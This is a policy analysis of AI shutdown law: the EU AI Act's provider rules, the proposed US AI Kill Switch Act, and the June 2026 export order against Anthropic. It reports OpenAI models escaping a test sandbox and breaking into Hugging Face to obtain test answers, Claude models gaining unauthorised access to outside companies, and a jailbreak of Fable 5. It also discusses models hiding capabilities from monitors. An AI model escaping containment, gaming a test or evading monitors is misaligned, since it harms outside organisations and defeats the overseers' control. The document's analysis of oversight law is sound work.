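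Many developers do not publish their training figures. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines give substitute thresholds to modifiers who cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model's training used. For a systemic-risk model, the substitute is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the first example is a provider if it has no way to estimate the original's training compute, but not if it knows the figure.

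The rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick points out that a provider's own later training, however extensive, never creates a new model. An order against a model would therefore presumably cover versions its provider had fine-tuned.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is far too high to cover someone who removes a model's safeguards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Someone who did this and published the result would not be a provider under the numerical test, even if the new version gave weapons advice that the original refused.

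The Commission could try to argue that a modifier below the one-third line still counts as a provider. According to Slaughter and May, the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safeguards could greatly increase the risk at almost no cost. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a modifier who stayed far below the line would have a strong defence.

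Unless that argument succeeded, the Commission would have no one suitable to give an order to. The original provider cannot stop the altered copies on other people's machines, and the modifier is not a provider of the model. A modifier that turned the altered model into a product would become the provider of a system, but the corrective duties described above would apply only if the system were high-risk. The Act's main protection is that the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce systemic risks, including before it publishes the weights.

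### Open-weight models and the security of weights

The Act exempts some open-source models from the duties to prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Their publishers are still subject to Article 93, because the definition of a provider includes those who supply a model for free. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, so others can learn much of what the documentation would have contained.

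Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption. Publishing the weights may make up for missing documentation, but it also gives more people access to a model that is just as capable of harm. Providers of these models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity whether or not the weights are public. Smaller models do not qualify either if their licence requires payment for commercial use, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Kimi K3's licence, which requires larger businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, would probably be too restrictive regardless of the model's size.

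The cybersecurity duty is the closest the Act comes to a duty based on possession, although it falls only on providers. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out what the duty involves. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to identify the attackers they intend to withstand, including outside groups and their own staff, and to protect unreleased weights by tracking every stored copy, restricting access and encrypting the files. These commitments end once the weights are available for download or the company has securely deleted them. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

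The Code is a fairly weak instrument, however. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the 2026 amendments confirm that following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the cybersecurity duty and have to show by other means that they meet it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office's evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post,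 according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. This cautious start fits the Commission's plan, described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers when those are insufficient.

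The Commission soon used tougher language. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had gained access to outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By early December the Commission had announced no withdrawal, recall or fine for a general-purpose model.

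Bot Mutiny reported that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exclusion might apply to OpenAI's agent, which had escaped from a testing environment. However, the guidelines treat development before release as part of a model's life, at least once the provider has placed that model on the market. If the exclusion did apply, the Commission could not use Article 93 against an unreleased model, even though a shutdown would be easiest at that stage, when the lab normally holds every copy.

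## The AI Kill Switch Act: a duty on companies that host large models

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would put the shutdown duty on large companies that run a model and sell access to it, whereas the European Commission can order only a model's provider to withdraw it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. Unlike SB 1047, its forerunner in California, the bill would let a public official order a shutdown without going to court.

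### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going US price for cloud computing. The Secretary determines that price. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not specify which date's prices to use. If the Secretary applied each year's prices, an older model could drop out of coverage as computing became cheaper, even though it was no safer.

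The company must also meet three tests, all at once:

- It operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A lab would easily meet all three tests if it spent $300 million on computing to develop a model, sold access to it through an app and an API, and earned $4 billion from it last year.

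None of the tests depends on who trained the model. The word "developer" appears only in the definitions of incidents, where the intentions of a developer or operator determine whether a model's conduct was unintended. A company that bought a finished model outright would be covered once it sold enough access, whereas SB 1047 would not have covered it. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major AI developers and "systems builders", and a systems builder need not have trained anything. A company that only stores a copy of the weights, or runs the model only for its own staff, is not covered because it does not offer the model to third parties.

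The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it covers new labs only after a delay. If a lab launches its first model in February 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December, the bill does not cover the lab until January 2028, however capable the model is. The test is also unclear for established companies, because the revenue must come from "such technology". If that phrase means one particular model, every new model would start with no revenue from the previous year, and a company that replaces its models every few months might never be covered. A court would probably avoid this result by counting revenue from all of a company's large models together, but the drafters could easily have made this explicit.

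The Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In doing so, the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, how capable the technology is, how companies deploy it, and how they make its weights available. The bill does not specify whether publishing weights should count for or against coverage. It could be a reason to extend coverage, since more people can misuse published weights, or to limit it, since a publisher cannot stop other people's copies.

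According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power to change that definition. The Secretary could not apply the bill to a company that operates or offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, because the bill itself exempts such companies.

### The abilities a covered company would need

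The duty to be able to stop a model would begin with another rule, also due within 90 days. The lab in the example would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how stopping inference differs from a shutdown. Presumably a lab could stop inference for an hour while keeping the model loaded, whereas a shutdown would take the whole system offline.

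Stopping inference is a powerful measure for a hosted model because the model has to run on the lab's machines each time an AI agent chooses its next step. Once the lab stops inference, the agent can't choose any more steps, even if it has been working through accounts on a dozen outside services. However, any ordinary programs it has already left on other machines can keep running.

The power over accounts is broad. The lab would need to be able to suspend any user whom it or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a serious incident, or merely of breaking the law or the service's terms. The bill does not require the lab to suspend everyone the Secretary names, but an emergency order could include suspensions.

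In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider graduated responses to a credible risk, including slowing a model down, reducing the computing available to it, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This duty is fairly weak because the Secretary could consider the milder measures and still leave them all out of the final rule. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would not be due for 180 days, so companies might have to follow the rule for three months before seeing any guidance.

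### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down; unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; the model concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. For loss of control, the bill gives the examples of a model that changes its safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

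Only one of these categories requires any damage, so the Secretary could act well before a catastrophe, but this makes the definition of lost control very loose. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. A lab with millions of users could see this every day, and since companies must report covered incidents within 15 days, CISA might receive thousands of trivial reports. Any order would still have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

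In another respect, the power is narrower than its supporters suggest. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that an incident has already occurred. If researchers found a way around a model's safeguards and nobody had yet exploited it, the discovery would not clearly fit any of the four categories. Yet the announcement cites the June order against Anthropic, which followed such a discovery, as a problem the bill addresses.

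A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity). It would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and explain how the order might affect them. This notice need not come before the shutdown, so a hospital that relied on the model might learn of the order when its software stopped working. The company would also have to confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then check, using an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

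The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. If the Secretary ordered a full shutdown by mistake and took a week to reverse it, the lab in the example would lose about $77 million in revenue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one.

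### Penalties, and what happens if a company refuses

CISA could fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as failing to maintain the required controls, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. When setting a fine, CISA would consider the company's culpability, good-faith efforts and previous violations, and whether it had reported itself. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

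These fines are large for a company near the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue from its models earns about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum daily fine and still profit from ignoring the order. Unlike the EU's fines, these have no overall limit, and they could reach $600 million after 30 days. A court order obtained by the Attorney General would probably worry executives more than the fines.

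One clause could undermine the duty. Under it, a technical defect that causes a violation is not treated as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty log or a late form, but read literally, it would also excuse a shutdown control that failed during an emergency because of a software bug, if the company fixed the bug in that time. The clause should exclude failures to carry out an emergency order.

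If a company refused to comply, CISA could not operate the controls itself, and the bill gives it no power over the data centre or the electricity supplier. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway system quickly. It adds that officials might not be able to find the right building, and that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The paper argues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 does better on hosted models because it requires the controls in advance, but it still relies on the company to use them.

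### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and ran them in an isolated environment. The only intended outside connection was a channel for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that channel and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke into its production systems to get them.

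Hugging Face detected the activity, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI identified its models as the source, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. An emergency order under the bill would similarly stop a model and preserve its weights.

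The Hugging Face breach gave the bill's sponsors their main example, but it probably did not prompt them to write the bill, although many accounts say it did. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits the OpenAI incident poorly. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they escaped. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concluded that the incident might not qualify for a shutdown order. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*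 argued that the bill excludes exactly the cases that led lawmakers to act.

The government could reasonably reply that the models' conduct was no longer testing once they broke out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could respond that its evaluation was still running and that the models were pursuing the goal it had given them, solving the test, by means it had not intended. The government's reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, but it would be risky to leave the question for a court to settle during an emergency.

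The op-ed *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, describes three similar cases since April in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies. These also happened during cybersecurity evaluations, after a vendor had left an internet connection open.

Some kind of testing exclusion makes sense because labs deliberately check whether their models will resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and they would have a reason to test less if every bad test result counted as an incident. The drafters could keep this protection by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

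Even a better definition might not have stopped the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI presumably had the shutdown ability the bill would require and could have ended its own test that day, but it misjudged the danger.

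An outside authority might have judged the situation differently, but only if it had known about it. The bill allows 15 days for an incident report, but according to the op-ed, the models were loose on the internet for four days. Moran's separate proposal, a seven-day deadline for reports to the Commerce Department, would also have been too slow. The Kill Switch Act would benefit from a rule like SB 53's, which requires a warning within 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life.

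### Models used only inside a lab

Even without the testing exclusion, the bill could leave a prototype uncovered. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on computing to train a model, then uses it only for its own research and sells nothing to anyone. The lab fails both the third-party test and the revenue test, so it has no duty to be able to stop the model, and the Secretary cannot give it an order. If the model became dangerous, the bill would not require the lab to shut it down, even though the lab held every copy.

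It is less clear whether the bill covers the internal models of a lab like OpenAI, which sells some models and keeps others to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, but the text supports another reading. The third-party test appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered technology contains only the $100 million test. Once a company is covered because of its public service, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an internal prototype that meets the $100 million test seems to be one.

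A company could answer that the tests refer throughout to "such technology", so each model must meet them separately. On that reading, GPT-5.6 Sol could be covered while the more capable prototype running beside it was not. The wording allows this outcome, though it would be odd for a law about dangerous capabilities.

Other AI rules have the same difficulty. Kwon and Casper (2026) studied frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that many either focus on external deployment or exempt research without clearly separating it from routine internal use. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, called for "greater visibility into internal deployments", mandatory reporting and well-defined government powers to respond, LawAI reported. H.R. 9917 provides much of the reporting and government powers but very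 little visibility into internal deployments.

The Secretary could fix part of this by rule, since one of the factors to consider is the need to cover companies whose activities could advance AI in areas such as cybersecurity. A lab that sells nothing might challenge such a rule by arguing that a power to "update" a definition does not include removing two of its three tests. It would be safer for Congress to add a separate test for expensive models that a lab runs internally.

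### The case for the bill

In the sponsors' announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter of the act, points out that no US law guarantees that a large AI company can shut down its own model. The government also has no clear procedure for ordering a shutdown. In June it had to use export law, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office calls an awkward fit. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

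Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. He describes the bill as a step in the right direction and says more work is needed on superintelligence. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets.

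Lieu stresses that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. In an August op-ed, he recalled testing an AI agent on a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with his real one. He told CNBC that Congress should pass the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill's controls suit closed-weight models best because their weights stay on the host's own machines.

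### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 does specify which official could issue an order and which companies could receive one. It is vaguer about what an order would shut off, since an "artificial intelligence system" could mean a single model, a product that contains it or a whole family of agents. Their criticism is strongest on justification, because the bill's definition of loss of control covers both a trivial coding error and a model stealing its own weights. The bill leaves the Secretary to distinguish between such cases when deciding what response is proportionate.

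Other critics think a switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this argument and dismisses the idea of an AI locking out its human controllers as science fiction. A CyberScoop article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency designed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article argues that a mandatory shutdown control would similarly create a weakness in banks, power grids and water systems that rely on AI agents.

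CyberScoop concedes that the comparison has limits, since the Clipper Chip exposed secrets and a kill switch threatens availability. A more important difference is that the bill gives the government no direct access to a model, and the company would operate the controls itself. Anyone who runs a hosted service can already turn it off, so for these companies the bill would mostly formalise what they can already do. It might still increase the security risk if it led a lab to build one fast control for every customer at once, which would be an obvious target for an intruder or a resentful employee. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown.

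The harm from a legitimate shutdown is harder to dismiss. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that emergency shutdown systems are standard equipment at refineries and chemical plants, which shows that such controls can be safe if engineers plan for them. But a refinery's system stops only that refinery, while stopping a popular model could interrupt thousands of unrelated organisations, including some that run essential services. The bill responds to this worry by referring to backup systems and critical infrastructure, but only in the instructions for writing the rule. Adding those references to the emergency power would be an easy improvement.

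CyberScoop also warns that foreign governments will hesitate to use American agents if a US official can order a shutdown. They may well hesitate, but the June order showed that Washington can already interrupt a hosted model without the bill. A published procedure with limits and an appeal might reassure foreign customers a little more than improvised use of export controls.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is not that an AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. The decision to continue the test in June gives this argument some support. Better monitoring and faster reporting would probably have helped more in that case than another off switch. But they don't replace a shutdown duty, because a warning is of little use if nobody is able or required to act on it.

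### Status in December 2026

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. House Democrats had elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House, on 18 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. If the bill does not pass before the session ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

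The next House may be more receptive. On 1 December Lieu said he expected more AI hearings and votes under Democratic control (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He also planned to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set minimum federal standards that states could strengthen, whereas the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on the most capable models, would have barred many state rules.

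Any of these bills would normally need President Trump's signature. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI systems that "we always have something to stop them". The remark suggests that he likes the idea of an off switch but may think the country already has one.

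## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: shutting down a hosted model

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a procedure for ordering a shutdown. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department caused one without such a procedure, by issuing an order against Anthropic under export control law. The order did not include an instruction to shut anything down, but the company took its two most capable models offline within hours.

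### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement had no end date, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality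 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave a reason but little evidence. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter contained no details, and that officials had given only a verbal description of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. The technique came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Washington Examiner's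 *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* instead links the order to a China-linked group's access to Mythos, but the company and the government's defenders both describe a dispute about the jailbreak.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign employees use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

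By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, more resources for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had just shown that it could shut a model down, and none of the four published promises concerns that ability.

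### How access to a model became an export

Export control law lets the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the authority, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules also apply inside the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

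BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular customers. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

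The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a customer in Canada.

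A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a person sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can send abroad. But users of a hosted API never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the file. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

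Outputs are a less natural fit. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify, but a recipe or a translation would not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

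The remaining question is whether giving someone access counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions remain on the BIS website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release of that technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS had none.

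The government could reply that access to a model lets rivals distill it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this by comparing the model to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic but is not conclusive, because distilling a model's abilities may be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

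No court had ruled on these arguments when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a judge to block.

### Whom the order bound

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic alone. It imposed no duty on other labs with comparable models or on Anthropic's customers.

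Anthropic was the models' author, the holder of their weights and the host of a public service, but the letter bound it because it supplied the models to foreign persons. Anthropic could keep the weights and let American employees continue to use them. It could also have continued to serve American customers if it had been able to identify them.

In this respect the order was narrower than the shutdown the AI Kill Switch Act describes. It fit the concern that foreign spies would use the models. If the danger had been that Mythos 5 was acting against its instructions inside Anthropic's network, the company could have complied fully with the letter and still left the model running, provided no foreign person had access to it.

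### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein accepts that the government had a plausible legal basis, but objects that the power lacks a clear standard for its use. The letter did not specify how dangerous a model had to be before the government could restrict it, or what evidence Anthropic would have to produce to have the restriction lifted. He argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days earlier. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessments found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism.

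The risk of favouritism was real. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

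David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made the government's case in public. By Rozenshtein's account, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused.

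Anthropic's tests undercut the claim that the jailbreak was serious. Every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the update. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

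But these tests measured only what one jailbreak had produced, and the government could reasonably worry about the next one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic describes as the best hacking abilities of any model. An official who believed the safeguards were failing had some reason to act before anyone found a broader bypass. If Anthropic is right that no company can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, though, the same reasoning could justify withdrawing almost any powerful model at any time.

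A standard would therefore have to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how hard they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score near zero for added ability. The scale is useful, but a company under investigation should not be the only one applying it.

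The government did not publish a standard afterwards. In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials still lack proportionate remedies for a model with a security problem.

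### Why the shutdown worked

Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so users depended on its service or on the cloud platforms that offered the models with its agreement. When access ended, customers had no file to load onto another machine. The government needed only one company to obey and did not have to find the customers or seize any equipment. Anthropic complied the same evening, although it disagreed with the order.

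Hosting also made the shutdown reversible and, later, selective. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to the approved organisations while everyone else remained cut off. It could not be selective on 12 June because it had no reliable information about nationality. A host that verified its customers' identities in advance could have complied more precisely, but its customers would have had less privacy.

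The speed of the shutdown harmed people who were using the models defensively. In the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, reported that the Firefox browser team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier version of Mythos. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

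Krikorian's other objection, which matters more for shutdown law, is that export controls work only on something "that lives in one place", and similar abilities were already spreading. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban, and the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Krikorian concedes that neither release proves Chinese models had caught up with Mythos. If the danger was the exploit in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to remove it, because other models could produce the same exploit. But if the danger was the stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, the order did reduce it for as long as no comparable model was available elsewhere.

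### Published weights and the rule of January 2025

To protect the free exchange of information, section 734.7 of the US export regulations largely excludes technology and software that are already public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion because Fable 5 was so widely available. This seems doubtful, since the many people who had used the model had never received the software. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, an order in June would have had a much weaker legal basis and little practical effect.

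The Biden administration had tried to control weights directly through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put some model weights on the export control list for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, unless their weights were already public. A lab would have needed a licence to send covered weights to data centres in many countries. The rule did not control the use of a model over the internet, so it would not have cut off foreign customers from Fable 5. It would have helped a later shutdown only indirectly, by reducing the number of copies on machines beyond the reach of American law.

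In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later the department still had no entry for model weights on its list, so it had to improvise with a letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS would define the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category of the list. Developers would then know whether their models were covered, although the exclusion for published technology would remain.

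### China's controls on sending models abroad

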